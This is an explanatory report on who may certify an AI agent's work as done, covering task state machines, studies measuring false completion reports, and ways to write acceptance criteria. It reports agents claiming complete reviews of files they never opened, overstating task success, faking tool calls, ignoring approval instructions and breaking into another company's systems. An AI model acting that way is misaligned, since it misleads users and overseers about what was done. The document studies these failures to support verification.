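# Who may certify that an AI agent's task is done: self-reported completion and verified closure

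## What separates a report of completion from a closed task

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other programs. At some point it stops and reports that it has finished. Closing the task is a separate decision, after which people and other programs treat the result as settled. Software that manages agents' work can record the report and the decision separately or treat the report as the decision, and that choice determines who may certify that the work is complete.

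The software project Lethean, whose developers run coding agents from written task files, found a gap between reported and actual completion in January 2026. One task file, a plan for a commerce system, was marked "95% done", but an audit put it at 75 percent. Nobody had built the internal firewall, which was meant to admit only requests on an approved list, and a single to-do item covered six separate warehouse features. Lethean's *Host Hub Task Protocol* (2026), which records what the developers learned, lists at least six tasks marked "complete" that were really 70 to 85 percent finished. The developers give no method for these percentages, and one team's audit cannot establish a general rate of false reports. The missing firewall is easier to verify because that only requires checking whether the code exists.

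The *submitter* is the person or agent that delegates the task and wants the result. The *worker* is the agent that carries it out, and its *completion claim* is a statement or status change indicating that the task is finished. The *verifier*, which may be a person, a program or another agent, checks the result against the *acceptance criteria*, the conditions that the submitter set before the work started. The *certifier* has the authority to close the task. A *verified close* moves the task to its final state after a check by a verifier other than the worker. Lethean's six "complete" tasks were *false closes*, meaning that they had the final status but did not meet their acceptance criteria.

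One party can hold several of these roles. Someone who asks an agent a question and reads the answer is submitter, verifier and certifier at once, so a separate closing step would be pointless. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, distinguishes responsibilities that end when the agent delivers from those that stay open until other people have assessed or approved the result. Even where delivery ends the job, success may not depend on the agent's report. In AndroidWorld, a test suite that the survey describes, an agent asked to send a text message succeeds only if the intended message is in the phone's message database.

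### A task's states, one by one

A state machine lists the states a thing can be in and the moves allowed between them. Bernstein's *Lifecycle State Machines* defines one for a system that distributes programming tasks among AI agents. A task has twelve possible states, and every change passes through a single piece of code, the kernel, which rejects any move not in its table.

A task that comes from a written plan starts as PLANNED and waits for a person to approve it. A task that the system creates while running starts as OPEN. An agent then reserves the task (CLAIMED) and begins work (IN_PROGRESS). If the agent finds it needs something from outside, the task becomes BLOCKED. If the agent splits the work, the parent task becomes WAITING_FOR_SUBTASKS. If the agent's process crashes or stops sending its regular signal, the task becomes ORPHANED, and a recovery routine saves the partial work,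 puts the task back in the queue or abandons it. If the agent reports success, the task becomes DONE.

In Bernstein, a task is DONE when the agent has reported completion but the check and the merge (joining the agent's changes to the main code) are still to come. A program called the janitor then checks for concrete signals, which Bernstein's architecture notes list as the existence of a file, passing tests and expected content in a file. The notes state that the janitor does not rely on agents' claims. If the checks pass and the merge succeeds, the task becomes CLOSED, which is final. If the janitor rejects the result, the task becomes FAILED and can return to OPEN, up to three times by default. If the merge fails, the task stays at DONE, according to *Task Lifecycle CLI*, the guide to Bernstein's commands. An agent's declaration that it has finished triggers an internal event called verify_requested,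 and only the janitor can trigger task_completed.

The janitor verifies tasks but does not quite certify them. Bernstein's *Quality pipeline* explains that the janitor never blocks a merge by itself. It passes its results to the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, and the orchestrator acts on them. An operator can instead give the closing decision to a person, using a setting that makes the system check the task, pause, and merge only after someone enters an approve command. That person does not have to look at the work, and the command guide includes a sample script that approves every pending task in a loop.

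The kernel also enforces less than the diagram suggests, because every move in the table has the same guard condition, a function that always permits the move. The table prevents a task from jumping straight from IN_PROGRESS to CLOSED, but it doesn't require a passed check or a particular caller for the move from DONE to CLOSED. Those requirements depend on the code that requests the move and on a separate access-control layer, which limits the moves an agent may make according to its track record. The kernel does record each move as an event with the time, the old and new states, the reason and the actor who triggered it, so an auditor can later find out who closed each task.

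Bernstein's documentation uses the word "done" inconsistently, so anyone who writes a script against the system has to know which meaning applies. *Task Lifecycle State Machine*, a chart of the same twelve states, defines DONE as "Task completed successfully", with no mention of a report. In the architecture notes, the janitor moves tasks into a "done" folder after its checks, so the word there describes work that has been checked, not merely reported complete. Some tasks also reach DONE without any claim from their worker. A parent task gets there when its subtasks finish, and an orphaned task gets there when the recovery routine has merged whatever the crashed agent left behind.

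The task statuses in Lethean's protocol are draft, ready, in_progress, needs_verification, verified and approved, with none called "done". The worker may tick off items on its own implementation checklist, but it must not mark any acceptance criterion as passed. When it finishes, it sets the status to needs_verification. A different agent, the verifier, then checks each criterion against the code and records what it found, with file paths, line numbers or test output. If every criterion passes, the verifier sets the status to verified. A person, the certifier, spot-checks that evidence and either sets the status to approved or sends the task back for another check.

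| Step | Bernstein | Who triggers it | Lethean | Who triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release for work | PLANNED → OPEN | a person | draft → ready | a person |
| Start of work | OPEN → CLAIMED → IN_PROGRESS | the worker | ready → in_progress | the worker |
| Completion claim | IN_PROGRESS → DONE | the worker | in_progress → needs_verification | the worker |
| Check passed | DONE → CLOSED | the janitor's result, plus a successful merge | needs_verification → verified | a second agent |
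| Check failed | DONE → FAILED, then OPEN on a retry | the janitor's result | needs_verification → in_progress | a second agent |
| Sign-off | optional pause before the merge | a person | verified → approved | a person |
| Sign-off refused | rejection and cleanup, if the pause is on | a person | verified → needs_verification | a person |

The two systems differ most in how they enforce their rules. Bernstein enforces them in code. Lethean gives them to agents as instructions in a text file and records each task's status in another text file that the agents edit, so a worker that ignored its instructions could type "verified" itself. Lethean's developers list an interface with separate calls for completing and verifying a task as future work. The protocol's order of steps is also a weakness, because the verifying agent moves a task that passes into the folder for released work before the person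 has approved it. If other agents treat that folder as their list of finished work, they may act on the task before the person decides.

### When the worker's status is final

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets an agent delegate work to another agent, often one run by a different organisation. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An A2A task can be in one of nine states, four of which are terminal: COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED and REJECTED.

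Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference page for the data types, defines COMPLETED to mean that a task has finished successfully. The agent doing the work sends the status updates, and there is no state for "accepted" or "verified". REJECTED means that the worker has declined the task, and no state lets a submitter mark a result as unsatisfactory. In the sample code that Ghumare reproduces, the worker's program publishes its result and, in the next statement, sets COMPLETED with the text "Done!". Sending another message to that task then produces an error.

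A2A lets a claim of completion move a task to its final state, after which the task can't restart. A2A's *Life of a Task*, a project page from 2025, argues that this rule matches each request clearly to its output and spares developers from deciding whether to reopen an old task or start a new one. For example, a client who receives a picture of a sailboat and wants the boat red opens a second task that refers to the first. In a passage on tracking revised outputs, the page calls the client "the real judge" of an acceptable result, and therefore leaves it to the client to record which version is current.

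A2A is closer to a system with no certifier than to one in which the worker certifies its own work. A careful submitter can treat COMPLETED the way Bernstein's orchestrator treats DONE, run a check, and keep its own record of acceptance. But the protocol does not require this, and a submitter that skips the check has only the worker's claim. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, also lists "completed" as a terminal status.

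### What acts on the final state

A premature "completed" status does more than annoy the people who read it, because other work starts from it. *Life of a Task* gives an example in which a client requests a flight to Helsinki and, once that task finishes, sends two more based on it, for a hotel and a snowmobile trip. A spa reservation follows when the hotel task is complete. If the flight agent reported success but no booking existed, the other three tasks could all be marked COMPLETED before anyone noticed. Each of those statuses might be accurate about what its worker did, but the client would have a hotel room in Helsinki and no flight there. Correcting the flight task's status would not cancel the other bookings.

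*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for agents that hire other agents and treats closing a task as a distinct step. The worker's output stays provisional until it passes a check. This may be the submitter's own inspection, an audit by a trusted third party, a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or a vote among several agents whom the system pays for agreeing with the majority. The submitter can formally close the task only after the check succeeds, and closing it triggers payment, an update to the worker's reputation, and the assignment of liability.

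An agent's claim of completion can't close a task, because closure releases the payment and creates a permanent record. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) holds the payment in escrow until it receives a signed approval from the submitter or an authorised third party. The submitter also signs a certificate stating that a named agent completed a named task to a given specification on a given date. The certificate goes into a permanent log that future submitters consult before hiring, so a wrong entry would keep misleading people who never saw the work.

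Chains of delegation multiply the effect. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C for part of the job. A has no contract with C and cannot check C's work directly, so B must verify it. When B delivers, A checks B's own contribution and the signed statement that B verified C's. Each certificate is therefore evidence for the one above it. If B passed along C's claim without checking it, A would hold a validly signed statement about a check that never happened. If C's work then proves faulty, the framework still lets A hold B liable for the loss and lets B seek recourse from C, but A has by then built on the faulty part.

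When work is hard to judge, the framework relaxes its own rule. The worker posts a financial stake before starting, and the system assumes success unless the submitter challenges the result within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If no challenge comes, the task closes on the worker's claim of completion, without anyone having checked it. The stake gives the worker a reason to be honest, but it penalizes the worker only if the submitter notices the fault in time and thinks the dispute is worth posting a bond. An error discovered after the deadline still lowers the worker's reputation. The framework is a design that has not been put into operation, so it is unknown how often submitters would let the period lapse.

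A more modest remedy is to record more about each task. Dotta (2026), the creator of Paperclip, a platform for managing agents, begins the talk *What Does Done Even Mean?* with an agent that opens a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), passes the tests, closes the issue and comments "Looks done to me." The change may be fit to merge but not to deploy or to announce to customers, and a single check mark cannot record these distinctions. Dotta proposes storing "done" as an object with several fields: the artifact, the scope of the claim, the standard, the evidence, the verifier, the person with authority to sign off, the remaining risk, and the next action. In the worked example, the entry "tests pass" is marked as reported by the author, while verification and sign-off are both "pending".

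Dotta also raises the objection that work stops while it waits for approval. Agents produce results faster than people can inspect them, so requiring a person to sign off on every task leads either to a backlog that nobody clears or to approvals given without inspection. This objection concerns who should certify and for which tasks. It doesn't weaken the case for keeping two records, since a second field takes almost no storage and a program can fill it in.

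### Older precedents

The distinction between reported and verified completion predates AI. Bugzilla, the bug tracker that Mozilla released in 1998, has separate statuses for a bug that a developer considers dealt with (RESOLVED) and one whose resolution a tester has confirmed (VERIFIED).

Some office software also separates a report of completion from a closed task. Paperless Pipeline's *Agent Checked Tasks* describes a checklist for transaction files in which the "agents" are human. When an agent ticks a task, it gets a distinct mark and disappears from the agent's list and reminder emails. It stays open on the administrator's list, highlighted in orange, until someone with the right permission confirms it or sends it back. The stated reason is that the compliance file has to show who verified what. An administrator can also close a task that no agent has reported as done.

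Accountants call the general principle separation of duties. The clerk who enters an invoice does not also approve its payment, so a mistake or fraud has to get past two people. Software assurance uses a similar practice, independent verification and validation, in which a group outside the development team checks a critical system before anyone relies on it. Both practices assume that the second party can see what the first one missed, but this is not guaranteed when the worker and verifier are copies of the same model.

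## How often agents report work done that is not done

Separating an agent's report from the decision to close the task takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the reports are wrong often enough to matter. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents report work done that is not done. Their headline figures range from 3 to more than 80 percent, mostly because the groups counted different things.

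A *false success* is a claim of completion that the actual state of the files, database or service contradicts. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, whether or not the result is correct. An agent that says it reviewed every file but skipped half of them has overclaimed, even if it found every fault. An agent that accurately lists every command it ran, but concludes that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no booking, has produced a false success without overclaiming.

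### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaims with a test suite called OverclaimBench. They gave each agent a folder of material and asked for a short assessment. The five tasks were a security audit of a billing service, a security review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog. The folders held between 100 and 519 files that counted towards the score. Even the largest folder would have filled only 76 percent of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models, so those models did not leave files unread for lack of room.

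Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. Each agent was instructed to state how it had scoped its review, and was not pressured or invited to exaggerate.

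To measure reading, the researchers first listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file in the folder. They then searched everything the agent's tools had returned and counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines turned up. A file name in a directory listing did not count, but a search that returned a single line did, and so did a line that reached only a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts for part of the job). Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

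An agent can reasonably skip files as long as the user learns about it. A human reviewer might also search a large codebase for risky patterns and read only the matches. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, received each of the 774 reports with a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. It found that 152 reports disclosed the gap, 409 explicitly claimed a complete reading, and 213 did neither. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, which gives 622 reports, or 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs. When they repeated each judgment eight times, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 percent of the reports, which shows that it was consistent but not that its verdicts were right.

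Some of the false claims are flagrant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 1 of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them, including one that contained a serious defect.

The silent cases are more debatable. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. A reader who knows what compiling does might have noticed the gap. Counting only explicit falsehoods gives a stricter figure of 409 reports, which is 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs and 35.9 percent of all runs.

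Whether silence about a gap counts as misleading also changes which models look bad. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs and falsely claimed full coverage in the other 36. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 54. If both false claims and silence count, the misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59.0 percent for Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

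To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm with its response disabled, and recorded every line an agent would need to see to recognise each defect. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had seen all of those lines, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. They missed 58.2 percent of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, against 32.4 percent in runs where they touched every file. The false claim does not cause the misses. Agents missed even more, 76.8 percent, in runs where they admitted a gap, partly because many of those runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to see. But users who were told of a gap knew that the review was partial and could ask for the rest.

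Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models on long reading jobs, with 600 runs that had to split the work among subagents and 600 that could not. Agents touched every file in 405 runs with subagents and 258 without, and the share of planted defects they reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the misleading share also rose, from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. The researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty.

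A submitter has reason to read the same data more favourably. Because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 in 600 runs. The two percentages also describe different sets of runs, since delegation had removed many of the incomplete ones. The figure for Opus 5 with subagents is based on six reviews. Delegation does add the risk, as in a chain of contracted agents, that the main agent passes on a helper's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges this behaviour in its system card for Opus 5.

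These rates come from long, tedious reviews. The researchers designed the folders to require thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9 percent rate of incomplete reading is weak evidence about an agent asked to fix one function in one file. They also refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have biased the results against that model.

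### Reports in real programming sessions

Evidence from ordinary work avoids the problem of tuned tasks, but it captures only the false reports that someone notices. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded from September 2024 to April 2026. They used an AI model to find episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, then a second pass to discard those that the conversation did not support. Of the 16,118 episodes that remained, 22.58 percent involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a premature claim that the work was complete.

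The 22.58 percent figure is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports were false. Accurate reports and undetected false ones produce no complaints. Over the period, complaints became less frequent overall while the share about self-reporting grew. Agents may have improved faster at programming than at describing their work, or developers may have started checking reports more closely, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

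Tang and colleagues also found agents that ignored an instruction to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, even after the developer had objected repeatedly. Lethean's protocol relies on the same kind of instruction.

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions whose developers had agreed to share their logs. They took one work report from each session where they could, which gave them 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established.

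By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The task may still have succeeded in these cases, since a report that correctly describes a working feature but misstates the number of changed files also counts. The count may be too low, because some claims could not be resolved for lack of records, yet their reports stayed in the total.

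Yang and colleagues sorted the errors into types using another set of 339 claims, which developers had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They started from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, so the proportions below describe only errors that somebody caught. A few claims fall into two categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
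|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although the page's inline controls still used the old text fields |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A to-do count that supposedly rose from 6 to 14, when the folder held ten items |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A diagnosis that blamed one audio component for silence, with no test to isolate it |
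| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Production "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

An agent can do much of the work and still be wrong to report a task done. In one case, a user wanted changes delivered to an existing pull request. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main one. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed to the branch name it expected, but that didn't update the pull request either. Finally, it found the contributor's copy and delivered the change there. A verifier could have caught the first failure within seconds by opening the pull request, but not by rerunning the tests.

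Yang and colleagues also measured what happened in 286 cases after a user challenged a false report of completion. On average, the user needed 4.29 further turns, and the agent spent 12.71 minutes responding and running tools. A few long cases raised these averages. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, while one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading, testing and typing while the agent waited. They include the time the agent spent finishing the original work, which would have been needed even after an honest report, so the 12.71 minutes can't all be attributed to the false claim. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, against 17.90 percent in a comparison sample, though some of that difference may reflect frustration with software that still didn't work rather than with the false report.

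### Claims compared with a database

Unlike these two approaches, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) directly examines how often an agent reports success after failing. It uses 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test suite in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. A program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have newer successors.

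Advani classified the agents' 1,730 failures by the wording of the closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a completion phrase, such as "successfully" or "all set", and no phrase that admitted failure or handed the customer to a person. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Under this rule, 616 failures were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. Phrase matching is crude, but a human reader agreed with it on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200 unambiguous cases.

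False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks, but 3 percent in the telecom tasks. To explain the gap, Advani points to the simulated customer's ability to check the state independently in the telecom tasks, whereas only the agent can change the records in the other two settings. A customer who sees that the fault persists can object before the agent signs off, so the agent has little room to declare the problem solved.

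The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, though it is plausible and, if true, would support having submitters take part in checking. Telecom is the only one of the three settings where the customer can check, and its rate rests on 15 false successes. The tasks differ in other ways too. Agents failed about 11 percent of the telecom tasks and about 22 percent of the others, so the kinds of failure may also differ. The phrase list could have contributed to the gap, since it includes refunds, reservations and orders, which are shop and airline terms. It probably can't explain the whole gap, because the telecom rate would be only about 21 percent even if every ambiguous case were a false success. Advani presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and a proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

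The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

Advani's second data set, from a test suite called AppWorld, is mainly of historical interest because its agents ran on older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). But the agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody had to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, 1,425 (75.8 percent) were marked "success". Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they wrote any status, which made the field uninformative about the outcome.

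### From a share of failures to a share of claims

A certifier who receives a completion claim doesn't yet know whether the task failed. The useful figure is therefore the share of success claims that are false, and a share of failures can be a very poor guide to it. Suppose an agent completes S tasks and fails F. Let f be the fraction of its failures that it reports as successes, and c the fraction of its real successes that it reports as such. Then

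false share of success claims = fF ÷ (fF + cS)

Tau2-bench had 616 false successes (fF) and 8,146 real successes (S). If the agent claimed every real success (c = 1), 616 of its 8,762 success claims were false, or about 7 percent. Advani gives percentages for the airline and retail tasks, and the counts in the next table are calculated from those percentages and the total.

| Tasks | Real successes | False successes | Share of failures | Share of success claims |
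|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 177 | 45% | 11.2% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 424 | 47% | 11.9% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All three | 8,146 | 616 | 36% | 7.0% |

The assumption about c makes these figures slightly too low if some successful runs ended without a clear claim. At c = 0.8, the overall share would be 8.6 percent. Counting all 361 ambiguous cases as false successes would have a larger effect, raising the share from 7 to 10.7 percent.

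The formula also shows that the share of success claims that are false depends on how often agents fail as well as how often they misreport failures. Airline agents failed 22 percent of their tasks, and about one in nine of their success claims was false. If the same agents were given harder work and failed 60 percent of the time, while still misreporting 45 percent of their failures, 40 percent of their success claims would be false. The AppWorld results support this. Its two usable agent designs failed most of the time, and 1,425 of the 2,014 "success" statuses they wrote, or 71 percent, were false.

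*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each, in which an agent controls a simulated two-armed robot. To finish, the agent makes a call that states whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the physical result without telling the agent. GPT-6 Astra claimed success 57 times and was wrong 3 times, or 5 percent. Claude Opus 5 was wrong in 13 of 49 success claims when it ran in the researchers' own control program and in 11 of 41 when it ran in Claude Code, about 27 percent in each case. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in only 15 of its 75 attempts and falsely claimed success in 19, so at least 56 percent of its success claims were false.

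Astra's record suggests that a strong model can be right about its own success most of the time, at least when the claim is a single yes or no about a visible result. But the numbers are small, and judging from camera images whether a bowl sits on another bowl is quite different from confirming a refund. Three of the claims, or 5 percent, were also wrong, and nothing in them distinguished them from the correct ones.

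The same conversion works for the other studies. In OverclaimBench, agents touched every file in 366 runs. Even if all 366 reports claimed a complete reading, the 409 false claims would still make up about 53 percent of such claims. For real coding sessions, the scores Yang and colleagues publish for an automatic detector imply that roughly 480 of 2,356 checkable claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. Those claims are individual statements within reports, many about details, so they are not directly comparable to a customer-service agent's announcement that a refund has gone through.

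### Why the reports go wrong

Smyth and colleagues suspect that the way developers train these models leads them to report unfinished work as done. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the agent's summary without inspecting the work, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. A milder explanation is that the training tasks were so easy that the models always did what they reported. Training would then never have separated doing the work from saying it was done, and the two would differ only when the work became long and dull.

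The evidence that training rewards cause false completion reports is indirect, and OverclaimBench did not test this link. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and their reports were misleading in 93.6 percent of incomplete runs. Perhaps the training did not carry over from impossible tasks to tedious ones, where the agent has no obstacle to report.

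Other false reports look more like unchecked assumptions. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added calls to set up missing database tables and reported, without checking, that the tables would now exist. The setup routine discarded every command because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof. Runs that approved it had restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, so there was no fault left to report. Reasoning at length does not necessarily help. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview often used its reasoning to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

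For a further 56 of their 339 claims, Yang and colleagues found that the agent had run a check, but the check was narrower than the claim. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it in isolation, using a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

These explanations suit different cases. When an agent opens one proof and reports reading 240, no narrow test or reasonable assumption supports the claim, so a reward for apparent success is the more likely cause. The plugin case can be explained without such a reward. Training an agent to describe its own actions perfectly would remove the false claims about reading, but the agent could still infer too much from a test that passed.

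These measurements count false reports whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Advani compared closing messages with a database, Lyu and colleagues compared a yes-or-no claim with a physical outcome, and the other researchers compared reports with records or with developers' objections. An agent that lost track of what it had read would receive the same label as one that concealed it. There is some evidence of deliberate falsification. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls, from agents that expected a scorer to read them. Comparing a report with the agent's record can expose an overclaim only if the agent cannot alter the record.

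## Writing acceptance criteria before the work starts

A verifier can catch a false report of completion only by comparing the result with a description of the intended result. For the agent that pushed its changes to the wrong branch, a suitable condition would have been "the existing pull request contains the new commits and shows no conflicts". The submitter should write such conditions before the worker starts, because a submitter who has already seen the work will tend to ask for what the worker happened to deliver.

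### The procedure, applied to a payment

Suppose some customers of an online shop pay twice because the connection drops after they press "Pay" and they press it again. The owner asks a coding agent to fix the payment service. An example requirement in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) is that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. The paper gives only this requirement and an imagined test result, so the criteria below are one way to fill in the rest.

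The submitter first describes the outcome from the customer's side, for example, "A customer who retries a payment after a failure pays once." This leaves the worker free to choose a method. If a more detailed condition turns out to be wrong, everyone can return to this description.

The outcome then has to be written as conditions that a stranger could test. "The service handles retries safely" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about what is safe, and a worker could claim to have met it by adding a warning message. A testable criterion gives the starting state, the action and the observable result, as in this example: "The client sends a payment request with a key, the server stores the transaction, the reply never arrives, and the client sends the same request with the same key. The database then holds exactly one transaction for that key." The key, known as an idempotency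 key, lets the server recognise a repeated request. The criterion requires exactly one transaction, rather than at most one, because a service that refused every payment would also never create a second.

For each criterion, the submitter names the evidence that the verifier must produce. Here the evidence must be a count of transactions in the database rather than the service's reply, because a faulty service could store two transactions and still answer "already paid". The verifier should also remove the key check from a copy of the program and confirm that the test then fails. Programmers call such a deliberately broken copy a mutant. If the test passes on the mutant too, it is not evidence that the key check works.

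The acceptance criteria must also cover what should stay the same. For example, the easiest way to stop double payments is to reject any second payment of the same amount within ten minutes, but that would also stop a customer from buying two identical tickets. The criteria should include limits on the method too, such as a ban on editing existing tests.

Some questions will have no answer yet, such as what should happen if the same key arrives with a different amount, or whether an empty key counts as a key. Sion and April deliberately left the empty-key question open in the specification of a service they built for testing. If nobody records such a question, the worker has to choose an answer, and any tests it writes will confirm that choice.

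Finally, the submitter approves a dated version of the list before the worker begins. An agent can draft the list, but it cannot decide whether the list describes what the submitter wants.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A retry after a lost reply leaves exactly one transaction | A test drops the reply, retries and counts the database records; the same test fails on a copy without the key check |
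| A retry after a request that never reached the server leaves exactly one transaction | A test drops the request, retries and counts the records |
| A customer who logs in again and retries with the same key pays once | A test adds a new login between the two requests and counts the records |
| Two purchases with different keys remain two transactions, even at the same price | A test makes both purchases, and the existing tests still pass |
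| Simultaneous retries that reach different copies of the service leave exactly one transaction | **Not verified:** the test environment runs only one copy |

The criterion about logging in again is easy to overlook. A program that ties each key to a login session would pass the two tests above it and still charge this customer twice. After a pilot, Sion and April revised their specification to say that keys belong to the user rather than the session.

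The last criterion covers a race in which two copies of the service each look for the key, neither finds it, and each stores a transaction. A test environment with one copy can't reproduce this. The submitter can pay for a larger test environment, keep the task open, or accept this particular risk in writing. Deleting the row would be worse, because readers would assume the four passing criteria were the whole requirement. The imagined report by Sion and April lists simultaneous retries as "not verified", next to a failure in which a request, a timeout and a retry left two stored transactions. It recommends blocking the release.

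A clear criterion can still be impossible for the worker to meet. *The Acceptance Criteria Problem*, published by Dealwork.ai, a marketplace for hiring AI agents, describes jobs that demanded a live link on the publishing site Medium from workers without an account there. Other jobs asked for a review of a firm's first quarter from workers who had none of its data, which encourages an agent to make some up. The company advises supplying the data, asking for the article as a file and treating publication as a separate job. It also contrasts "great content" with a data file whose columns match a given list and whose rows are all filled in. The second criterion is easier to check, though a file of invented numbers would pass.

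### The Verification Contract and the four gaps

Sion and April propose a formal version of such a list, the Verification Contract, which a person must approve before any code is written. For each requirement, it lists guarantees (claims that a test could prove false), the evidence needed to support them, and any open questions.

Their sample contract covers a service in which users may read only their own documents. It splits this requirement into four guarantees. Nobody gets a document without logging in. No request by one user returns another user's document, directly or through lists, search, page-by-page results or exports. The service rejects expired login tokens, and it never returns a deleted document. The evidence is tests over sequences of requests, trials with large numbers of unexpected document identifiers, and a check that the tests detect every deliberately altered version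 of the permission checks. The contract leaves open whether an administrator may read everything.

The contract is meant to save human attention. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person may be able to read it when the code is too long to review. The submitter can also demand more evidence for a permission check than for a tool that formats text. But a system with hundreds of requirements would need a very long contract, and people could approve it unread, as they can with finished work. Sion and April did not test this, and the verifiers in their experiment worked directly from a specification, without a contract.

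The contract addresses only part of what can go wrong between a submitter's wish and a running program. Sion and April identify four gaps between the two.

| Gap | What fails to match | In the payment example | What can address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The submitter's wish and the written specification | The specification forbids a second database record, but the card company still charges twice | The submitter's judgment when approving the contract |
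| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program stores a second transaction after a timeout | Checking the program |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | The visible tests retry once, but the program fails on the third attempt | Withholding some tests from the worker |
| Model | The assumed environment and production | Everyone assumed one copy of the service, but production runs several | Watching the running service and revising the contract |

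Checking the program against its specification can close only the conformance gap, and only as far as the evidence reaches. The reason is clearer in symbols. Let R be the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the environment and P the program. Success needs two things to hold:

S and W together imply R; P satisfies S

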